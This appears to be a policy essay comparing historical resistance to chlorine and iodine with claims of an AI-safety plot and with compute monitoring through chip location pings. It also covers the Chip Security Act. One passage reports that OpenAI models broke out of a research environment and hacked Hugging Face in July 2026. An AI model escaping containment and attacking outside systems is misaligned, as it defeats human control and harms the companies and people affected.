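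People blamed chlorine for colic, dead fish, withered flowers and bad tea, much as they later complained about fluoride. Some complained before treatment had started or while the plant was switched off, as residents of Grand Rapids did with fluoride in 1945. Race, who had an interest in the matter as Ottawa's city chemist, attributed most complaints to suggestion, but he also tested them. He kept minnows in treated water for months without losing any, and government scientists found no harm to roses, carnations or wheat. Fish eggs were very sensitive to free chlorine, however, and Canada's fisheries department decided to move its hatcheries. Ottawa's own plant had caused some of the complaints by releasing sludge that drifted back into the supply. Race advised engineers to get rid of bad tastes instead of trying to persuade customers that they were imagining them.

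Resistance was stronger where people believed that their water needed no treatment. Vancouver took its water from the mountains, and its boosters had advertised the supply's purity since the city's founding. During the Second World War, tests found more bacteria than before, and the federal government ordered chlorination. Local politicians and water managers rejected the tests as unreliable and cultivated public opposition, according to *Debating water purity and expertise* (Evenden, 2019). Residents held mass meetings, and some wondered whether the government had other reasons for the order, Evenden writes in a NiCHE essay, *Chlorinating Vancouver’s Pure Water for War*. The essay dates the measure to 1942, but Vancouver History's *Chronology 1943* dates chlorination to 6 October 1943, perhaps because the equipment took a year to install. Local authorities stopped chlorinating after the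 war. Chlorination returned in the late 1940s "with less notice", Evenden writes in *New Article* (2019), a blog post about his research. He thinks the dispute shaped later fights over fluoride, which Vancouver never added.

Christchurch, New Zealand, has resisted chlorine much more recently, with ordinary objections about need and local control. In 2016 contaminated water in another town, Havelock North, made more than 5,000 people ill, and Chris Lynch Media's *Will chlorine ever be removed from Christchurch's water supply?* mentions four deaths linked to the outbreak. The government then created a national water regulator, which made chlorination mandatory. In May 2023 the regulator told Christchurch, which draws very clean water from underground, that it would refuse an exemption. The mayor said he and his colleagues were "outraged" (Christchurch City Council, 2023). One councillor argued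 that the untreated water had never made anyone ill. The regulator's chief executive replied that the risk came from the city's pipes, not the groundwater. The requirement still stood two years later, as Lynch (2025) reported in *Experts confirm chlorine still required in Christchurch water*.

### Iodine in salt and in water

Too little iodine makes the thyroid gland in the neck swell into a goitre, and a severe shortage can damage a child's brain. Leung, Braverman and Pearce (2012) report in *History of U.S. Iodine Fortification and Supplementation* that before the 1920s, 26 to 70 percent of children in the American "goiter belt", which included the Great Lakes region, had a visible goitre. In Akron, Ohio, the physician David Marine and his student O. P. Kimball gave iodine to schoolchildren. About 0.2 percent of the treated children developed goitre, compared with more than 25 percent of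 the untreated. Kohn (1976) reports in *The Midwestern American "Epidemic" of Iodine-Induced Hyperthyroidism in the 1920s* that the untreated children were those whose parents had refused. Because parents could refuse, there was a comparison group that provided evidence the treatment worked, although families who refused may have differed in other ways.

The Michigan paediatrician David Cowie then persuaded salt manufacturers to add iodine voluntarily. He hired a chemist to show them iodine did not change the taste, and toured the state giving lectures. The first boxes went on sale on 1 May 1924, and within months more than 90 percent of the table salt sold in Michigan contained iodine, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's *A Grain of Salt* (2014). Shoppers could still buy plain salt. But a voluntary campaign can also be manipulative. Nursing Clio (2023) describes how goitre campaigners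 played on women's worries about their housekeeping and looks.

Doctors had warned that extra iodine could make some people's thyroids dangerously overactive, and deaths from overactive thyroids did rise sharply from 1926 to 1928. In 1927 one Cleveland clinic performed 2,700 thyroid operations, about six times its usual number. Many doctors blamed iodised salt, but several withdrew that claim after deaths fell back by 1929 while people kept eating the salt. Kohn leaves open how many deaths iodine caused. A bill to require iodised salt in every state failed in 1948, but at least 70 percent of American households have used only iodised salt since the 1950s.

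Some cities tried to put iodine in the public water supply in the same years. Kohn writes that Rochester, New York, did so, while the Milbank Memorial Fund says that the plan there "fell flat"; perhaps the city began and later gave up. Elsewhere, citizens' groups blocked or ended such schemes. Many of their members were Christian Scientists, whose church favours prayer over medicine. Iodized salt used the same substance for the same purpose, but each household could choose whether to buy it.

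### Five possible causes

Compulsion is the best supported of the five explanations, because iodised salt and iodised water differed in little except whether people could avoid them. The comparison isn't a clean test, since grocers and advertisers also promoted the salt, and Kohn does not count the cities that rejected iodised water. But Hess also found stronger opposition to smart meters where customers could not opt out. Compulsion alone does not explain the opposition, because more than 1,000 towns chlorinated their water without giving each household a choice. Martin reports that opponents of fluoridation say chlorine treats the water, while fluoride medicates the people who drink it. Iodised water also medicates people, and some cities rejected it too.

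Chlorine may also have succeeded because typhoid kills and tooth decay seldom does. People in Vancouver and Christchurch resisted chlorine when they saw no disease around them, which supports this explanation. But citizens blocked iodised water even though goitre was presumably common and conspicuous in the cities that considered it.

Invisible exposure explains resistance less well. People bought iodised salt even though they couldn't taste the iodine. They can taste chlorine, and the taste gave Vancouver's objectors one more grievance. A visible benefit may matter more than whether people can detect the exposure. Parents in Akron could watch a child's goitre shrink, but nobody sees the cavity that fluoride prevented. Chlorine prevented a deadly disease, and its benefit showed up quickly in the typhoid figures, so we can't tell from its success which of the two mattered.

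Distant promoters angered people in Vancouver and Christchurch, but they also overruled local decisions, so compulsion could account for the anger. Distance alone explains little, since the Morton Salt Company met little resistance when it distributed iodised salt nationwide from Chicago, while voters in Stevens Point rebelled against their own council.

Documented misconduct came too late to start the disputes. Opponents in Stevens Point had organised before the council's secret order, PG&E's manager infiltrated groups that already existed, and most Singaporeans had joined the tracing scheme before they learned that police could access its data. The 5G rumour led to the worst violence without any comparable scandal. If Leal did act in secret, Jersey City is also an example of a measure surviving a bad start. Misconduct is still wrong whether or not anyone protests, and it gives people good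 reason to remain suspicious.

Every organised campaign has, almost by definition, political entrepreneurs who build a following by taking up a grievance. Ontario's opposition leader, for example, called smart meters tax machines and promised to unplug them. To test how much influence political entrepreneurs have, researchers would need to find places where they tried to start a campaign and failed. Such people probably affect how large a dispute becomes more than whether it begins.

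The period in which a measure was introduced explains less about the resistance to it than one might expect. Chlorination spread before broadcasting and the Cold War, at a time when people may have deferred more to doctors, but citizens were already blocking iodised water in the 1920s, and Christchurch residents were fighting chlorine a century later.

### Which responses have evidence behind them

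The table ranks seven responses by how good the evidence is that they reduced opposition. None of the evidence is strong, and a response can be right even if it does not reduce opposition.

| Rank | Response | Best evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opt-out | Opposition to meters eased in several places; iodised salt survived a health scare | Campaigners moved on to the fees |
| 2 | Narrower purpose | Most Dutch households ended up with a smart meter | One country; Norway's more private app had fewer downloads |
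| 3 | Withdrawal | Vancouver and Calgary each stopped a measure and later restored it | People lose the protection in the meantime |
| 4 | Public vote | Calgary's voters chose to restore fluoridation | One city, and opponents can ask for another vote |
| 5 | Independent measurement | Tests made a widespread meter fault unlikely | Protest moved to health; 5G readings did not prevent the fires |
| 6 | Legal limits | Participation in Singapore stayed high | The government had made it compulsory |
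| 7 | Waiting | The 5G rumour and the iodine scare both faded | Fluoridation remains in dispute after 80 years |

Opt-outs come first because Hess could compare them across several places. He expects them to ease privacy worries more than health worries. Swedish utilities went further, letting people who considered themselves sensitive to radio waves refuse a meter and helping them shield their homes. Opt-outs can still lead to new demands. In Maine, campaigners who had won one later supported a bill that would have required a return to mechanical meters.

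Measurement can settle a dispute only if both sides accept the method. BC Tap Water Alliance's *The Anti-Chlorination League* shows that Vancouver's water managers rejected the bacterial tests, and that a group of opponents in nearby Victoria dismissed one standard test in advance as unsound. Waiting is a poor response to a disagreement about values, which does not fade as a rumour can. The council of Centralia, Washington, was still debating fluoride in October 2026 and voted five to two to keep adding it, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Fluoride will stay in Centralia water supply after split council vote* (2026).

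This evidence concerns protest, votes or participation, and none of it shows that people came to trust the authorities more. People may stop protesting because they are resigned. Vancouver's residents came to tolerate the taste of chlorine during the war, but local authorities unplugged the equipment as soon as the war ended. An agency that only counts complaints could also choose the wrong response, because in Petersen's vaccine experiments, openness about side effects lowered acceptance but raised trust.

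### Questions for a proposed measure

The comparisons above rest on six measures with well-documented histories, and several of the possible causes usually occur together. The questions below are therefore based on hypotheses about what to look for, and a measure may still meet resistance even if the answers are good.

- Do the people affected agree that there is a danger where they live? Vancouver and Christchurch did not.
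- Can someone refuse, at what cost, and does refusing remove the thing that worries them?
- Does the measure treat a shared system, or does it act on people or collect information about them?
- Who made the decision, and can the people affected get it changed?
- What else could the operator do with the equipment or the data, and what prevents that apart from a promise?
- Will critics accept the method of measurement before they see the results?
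- How will people be able to tell whether the measure works, and who can stop it if it doesn't?

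## AI safety described as a plot, 2023 to 2026

In American AI policy, accusations of a plot came while most of the safety rules in question were still proposals, whereas opponents of fluoride and smart meters were reacting to something an authority had installed or was about to install. The AI accusations target the people who propose the rules. Most start from facts that anyone can check and then add claims about hidden motives.

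### Donors and fellows in Washington

On 13 October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article on the influence of Open Philanthropy. This grant-maker is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often prioritizes preventing global catastrophes. In 2022 Open Philanthropy effectively created the Horizon Institute for Public Service and set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows. More than a dozen AI fellows were soon working in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. One had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI developers.

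The money also went to the think tanks that advise Congress. RAND received more than $15 million in 2023 to study risks from AI and biology. A Georgetown University centre received $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive is married to Anthropic's president.

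These links are documented, and some were already public because Horizon named its fellows on its website. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such salaries, and other groups do the same. Critics inferred that the fellows would focus Congress on distant catastrophes rather than present harms such as bias, and that licensing would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board that oversees congressional ethics investigations, asked for full disclosure of who was paying. This is an ordinary conflict-of-interest objection, and disclosure would partly address it.

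Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Open Philanthropy had written in 2022 that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that it expected no particular worldview. Open Philanthropy argued that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and help smaller ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", so not all the supposed beneficiaries of licensing wanted it.

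In one secretive episode in April 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND circulated a licensing proposal and asked recipients to keep it "off the public internet". He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff. RAND explained that the document was not final. People often circulate drafts privately, but the request gave critics a reason to wonder what else they had not seen.

Other outlets retold the story in more sinister terms. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune, described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". Naked Capitalism published *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), and The New American, the magazine of the John Birch Society, wrote of the network's "tentacles". In the 1960s, the society had warned that fluoridation could lead to mass drugging.

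In *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, the Washington Examiner later counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The newspaper also reported that some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI and against overly burdensome rules. That makes a hidden common purpose less likely, although a donor can shape a debate without giving anyone orders, by choosing whom to train.

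### False claims about California's SB 1047

In 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener proposed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans and hire outside auditors every year. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) compares four popular claims about the bill with its text.

| Claim | What the bill said |
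|---|---|
| Developers must prove that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe | It asked for "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean full certainty |
| Developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse | Perjury requires a statement that the developer knows to be false |
| The "kill switch" would end open-source AI | The wording was ambiguous until the final version limited it to models under the developer's control |
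| It covers start-ups and academics | It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, or $10 million to adapt |

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, promoted the jail claim. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, made a claim closer to the text, that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" could lead to jail, but left out that the developer had to do so knowingly.

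A claim about a bill can be false without alleging a plot. In a letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) called protecting Californians "a laudable goal" and argued that the bill would not achieve it. House Science Committee Democrats objected that the bill relied on safety tests that did not exist yet. Other opponents alleged a plot when they explained why the bill existed. The newsletter From the New World called it "a microcosm of Doomer influence", using a mocking name for people who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. It also described the bill's co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, as "Doomer-backed". The centre had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, which shows who shared its concerns but not whether the bill was good.

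The false claims probably changed the bill. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with the weaker standard of "reasonable care", and Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed. They also dropped the penalty of perjury. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Opponents had given him sound objections as well as false ones, so nobody can say how much the rumours influenced his decision.

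The most significant amendment came from Anthropic. According to The Nation (2024), the company asked legislators to drop "broad pre-harm enforcement", and in the final version the attorney general could sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent. That request is hard to reconcile with the theory that Anthropic wants strict rules to crush smaller rivals. It fits better with the concern that companies support regulation in public and then weaken it.

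### Regulatory capture

Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies which ask for rules may simply want to crush future competitors (Platformer, *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*). On 14 October that year, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that hurt start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). His White House colleague Sriram Krishnan wrote of an "AI safety industrial complex" that wanted to "sneak in" national rules through California (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

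Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed to SB 53, a narrower law that California had passed that September. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures and exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic supported that exemption and had proposed an early version of it. Amodei added that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

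Regulatory capture is real and widely studied. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms want demanding rules because newcomers cannot afford to comply. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more broadly, as policy that harms the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. Under this definition, lobbying alone is not capture, and neither is a bad law that companies had no part in.

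In early 2024, researchers held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important channel of influence, such as persuading officials that regulation would make the United States lose a race with China. Most feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Companies using regulation against competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert dismissed the idea because training runs that cost a billion dollars already keep newcomers out.

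Sacks and the scholars therefore use the same term for nearly opposite fears. The study is small, and it predates both SB 53 and Sacks's accusation. Its lead author was a fellow at RAND, which Open Philanthropy funds. Still, Wei and colleagues are even-handed enough to question the sincerity of companies that accuse others of capture when it suits them.

Parts of Sacks's charge are true. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's total, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*, and it did back SB 53. Large companies can also generally absorb compliance costs more easily. But Gizmodo found little evidence that Anthropic alone was behind the state laws, and OpenAI also said it was pleased with SB 53. The revenue exemption spares the start-ups that Sacks wanted to protect, though not a mid-sized rival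 just above the threshold. Sacks has interests of his own, since his firm had invested in an AI start-up that July. His investments and Anthropic's revenue don't settle whether a particular rule is good for the public.

### A billion dollars and public opinion

In November 2025 Sacks went beyond accusing one company and argued that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had used "propaganda money" to turn Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a halt to advanced AI. Weiss-Blatt, who calls the movement "top down", traces much of the groups' money to a few donors, chiefly Moskovitz, and estimates that these donors have spent more than $1 billion.

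The concentration of funding is well documented. A group that depends on one donor may hesitate to contradict that donor, and hundreds of organisations may look more independent of each other than they are. But donors spent the billion dollars on studying or reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, including technical research, so it was not a publicity budget. As evidence that the money changed minds, Sacks cited a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents and 39 percent of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many other ways that the gap cannot measure the effect of donations.

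Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognise, and also wants AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He also said that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs rather than extinction.

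### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI suspected a different hidden backer, Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now runs a competitor. Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to become a more conventional business. During the case, OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy brought one to Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the group Encode, as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

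Encode had three full-time employees and was working on SB 53 while legislators were still debating it. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked for all of Calvin's private communications about the bill. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another watchdog, wrote that if OpenAI had asked whether Musk funded his group, he would have answered "man I wish". Instead, he said, the company asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

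Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. He wrote that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments and had not fully disclosed its funding, which raised "legitimate questions". The brief was a fair reason to ask whether Musk was funding Encode, but it did not show that he was. The Decoder quotes Calvin as saying, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him". OpenAI also went well beyond the question of funding by demanding messages about a pending state law.

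Calvin also inferred that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. The breadth of the requests supports this inference but does not prove the company's intent. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Whatever the motive, the subpoenas gave people who already distrusted OpenAI a documented reason for their distrust, much as PG&E's undercover manager did for opponents of smart meters.

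### The president's "SICK conspiracy"

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. The next day, Trump rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added, according to *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026).

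On 14 September, Trump posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and alleged "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" that pleased only China (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026)). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, and Vance and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, backed him (Stan (2026), in *“I am the Hoax Buster,” Trump says of AI safety fears*). A few days earlier, Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, tied to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI (Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*).

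Several powerful people had indeed asked for the same thing within a few days, but they did so openly, and the hack gave them a common reason. They were also unlikely partners. Musk was among those calling for more oversight, and in April OpenAI had asked two states to investigate him for "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). OpenAI also paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after the hack, which would have been an expensive step if it had invented the danger.

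Trump's posts also conflict with Sacks's theory. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks holds that the same leaders want regulation because it would make them richer. Regulation could ruin some companies and enrich others, but the two outcomes cannot both be true of Anthropic.

The president later softened his tone. On 4 October he announced a federal task force on advanced AI, and in November he told CBS, "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. He was also open to working with Democrats on them, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

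### What the public wants

Ten days after the "HOAX" posts, the AP-NORC research centre began polling 2,140 American adults. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said too fast, so the president had not persuaded most of his own party. Only 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI.

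A poll cannot show where an opinion came from, and donor-funded warnings may have influenced some respondents. But the answers do not closely match the donors' message. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that about eight in ten respondents wanted the government to give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A truck driver in Minnesota told them his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. To find out how much the donations matter, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the funded messages with similar people who had not.

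Officials and companies promoted fluoridation and 5G, and some residents alleged a plot. With AI safety, a president, his advisers and investors allege the plot, while most of the public wants restraint. Uscinski and colleagues found that Americans alleged conspiracies more when the other party held the presidency, so an accusation from the White House does not fit the usual pattern. A president also has more power than a resident to act on such an accusation. Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight when he returned to office and did not issue a fuller one of his own until June 2026. However, he opposed such rules well before he called them a conspiracy, so the accusation may be more a justification for his policy than the reason for it.

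The poll does not guarantee support for any particular measure. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still object to chip tracking or accept the claim that safety testing is censorship.

### Suspicion of the AI companies

Other people suspect that the companies have a hidden plan. In August 2026 the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense", though Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not denied it personally (Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). Baker's claim rests on unnamed sources. Amodei did say that AI tends to concentrate economic power because it needs so much computing, which is a reasonable worry even without a secret plan.

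Opposition to data centres has become an issue in major political races. Labow's summary of the AP-NORC poll covers the pace of AI, policy priorities and trust in politicians, so it measures unease but cannot show how many people believe that data centres serve a secret purpose. Some local grievances do not depend on that belief. Fortune reported in May 2026 that a Michigan farm town voted down plans for a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction began weeks later. Residents of Fairfax had a similar experience when PG&E refused to honour their council's moratorium on smart meters.

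Amodei attributes the public's hostility to "a crisis of trust" that marketing cannot fix. He writes that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that they have not yet delivered the benefits they promised.

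## Compute monitoring

Governments can monitor AI through its hardware, and one reason is that large data centres, like the one that angered a Michigan farm town, are hard to hide. Training the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, running for months in buildings that use as much electricity as a city. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML makes. A government with influence over these companies can find out where most new hardware goes. Algorithms and datasets are harder to track because anyone can copy them without a supplier noticing.

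Since 2022 the United States has used this influence to keep its most advanced chips out of China, but it loses track of many of them after they are sold. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, describes the export controls as hard to target well, partly because exporters and officials lack reliable information. Smugglers have exploited this, and American lawmakers now want chips with built-in location verification.

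### From sales records to remote shutdown

Compute monitoring can mean any of four powers, and a person who accepts one may have good reasons to reject another. The electricity meter is a rough comparison.

| Power | What the monitor gains | Counterpart in electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing who bought chips | Names and quantities | The utility's customer list |
| Verifying where they are | A country or site, and the fact that a chip is running | The address of the meter |
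| Learning what they compute | The type of work, or its content | Hourly readings |
| Switching them off | Control over whether the owner can use them | A remote disconnection switch |

Governments already know much about who receives exported chips, because a company that applies for an export licence has to name its customer. Checking the chips' location reveals little more about the customer's business. Monitoring what the chips compute is far more intrusive. Power use and network traffic can help distinguish training a new model from running a finished one, but closer inspection could expose trade secrets or people's conversations with a chatbot. Remote shutdown could stop a smuggler, but it would also give whoever controls it power over hospitals, banks and foreign ministries that run their software on the same chips.

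Engineers can build a location check that does nothing else. But the keys and software that let a chip prove its location would also make it easier to add other functions later, so a promise not to add them needs more support than the first version's design.

### Finding a chip by signal delay

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists three main approaches: satellite positioning built into the chip, signals sent to the chip and back (usually called pings), and geofencing, which limits what a chip does outside set boundaries. Satellite signals are weak indoors and can be faked. Geofencing does more than verify location, because it also gives someone a form of control over the chip. Most of the American debate therefore concerns pings.

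A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result. The server checks the signature and notes how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number until the server sends it. If *t* is the round-trip time and *v* is the speed of the signal, the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

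*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second in air and about 200,000 in glass fibre. If a chip replies within 10 milliseconds, or 0.01 seconds, it is no more than 200,000 × 0.01 / 2 = 1,000 kilometres away at fibre speed, or 1,500 kilometres at the speed of light in air. The calculation divides by two because the signal travels out and back.

| Round trip (milliseconds) | Maximum distance in fibre (km) | Maximum distance at light speed (km) |
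|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 5 | 500 | 750 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The light-speed figure is safer against someone trying to cheat, because they could replace part of the cable with a microwave radio link. The true distance is usually much shorter than either figure, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays.

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send chips to Singapore, and a server there receives a signed reply from one of the chips in 10 milliseconds. The chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia, but not on Hainan, the nearest large Chinese island, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. Officials learn only this, which is enough for an export rule about China. The method is much less useful in Hanoi, because the Chinese border is only about 140 kilometres away and a reply would have to arrive within 0.9 milliseconds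 to rule out China.

A slow reply does not establish where a chip is. After a 40-millisecond reply, the chip could be up to 6,000 kilometres from Singapore, a range that includes most of China, but it may simply have a bad connection. The time the chip takes to sign the number also makes it seem farther away. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for only 6, and the true limit is 900 kilometres. The server can safely subtract the 4 milliseconds only if the chip is known to be incapable of signing faster. A cheat can add delay but cannot remove it, so most errors make honest customers look suspicious, and someone then has to call or visit them.

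The method has other gaps. A chip that is switched off or disconnected from the internet does not respond. Someone who extracts the secret key can leave it on an ordinary computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shenzhen. A valid reply doesn't show who is using the chip or what program it is running, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia over the internet would pass the test. The pings do reveal when each chip is online, and pinging every minute instead of once a month would produce a fairly detailed record of a company's activity.

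### The Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. The bill would require companies such as Nvidia to include location technology in their chips before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Senate version published by the U.S. Congress defined a "chip security mechanism" so broadly that almost any protective feature in software, firmware or hardware would count. A later draft in the House Rules Committee's files added examples, including periodic inspections at the customer's site, certificates from an American company that it still controls its chips, and pings.

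The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text of the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42 to 0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) mentions a voice vote. The chairman, Brian Mast, said the bill was "about winning the AI Arms Race", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). He stated this purpose openly, but it may not reassure foreign customers who do not want to take part in such a race.

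The March text leaves the choice of mechanism to the Commerce Department, so the law might not put a tracker in any chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the new text and compares its deadlines with the original ones. Rehman is a blogger who has no legal experience and favours much faster action.

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips have a security mechanism | 180 days after the law passes | 1 year |
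| Exporters report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Officials assess stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Commerce requires the stronger mechanisms | "shall" | "may", within 2 further years |

If the law passed in December 2026, the stronger mechanisms might therefore not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, giving a smuggler time to borrow or move chips. Pings are less vulnerable to that trick because the server can send them without warning.

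The direct cost to the government is small. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes ten more employees at $240,000 a year each, or $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Licensed exporters and their customers would bear a larger cost, but the estimate excludes what exporters would spend on the mechanisms because the office does not count conditions attached to an export licence as a mandate.

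### What the industry says in public and in private

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill shortly before the vote. SIA (2026) called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that costly and unproven features could undermine trust in American chips abroad. Another trade group, ITI (2025), predicted in a letter that Chinese manufacturers would advertise their products as "tracking-free". DQI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have commercial reasons to verify location but argues that a government mandate would make the American state appear to control the technology.

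These are ordinary objections, though they come from companies that earn money by exporting chips. Supporters dispute the technical objection. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points out that Nvidia has called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop" and that prototypes run on its H100 chips. It adds that an industry will never be satisfied if it refuses to deploy a technology until someone has tested it worldwide. Two people told Reuters that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips to protect them from theft (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*). Six companies that track sensitive shipments also support the bill (Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*), though they would probably gain customers from it.

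Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist and one of the bill's sponsors, said in an interview published by MIT Technology Review on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia took a different attitude in private. When he discussed the safeguards with the company's representatives, he said, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that Nvidia did not answer requests for confirmation. Foster acknowledged that the company "never put anything in writing", so the claim rests on his memory of conversations that support his own bill.

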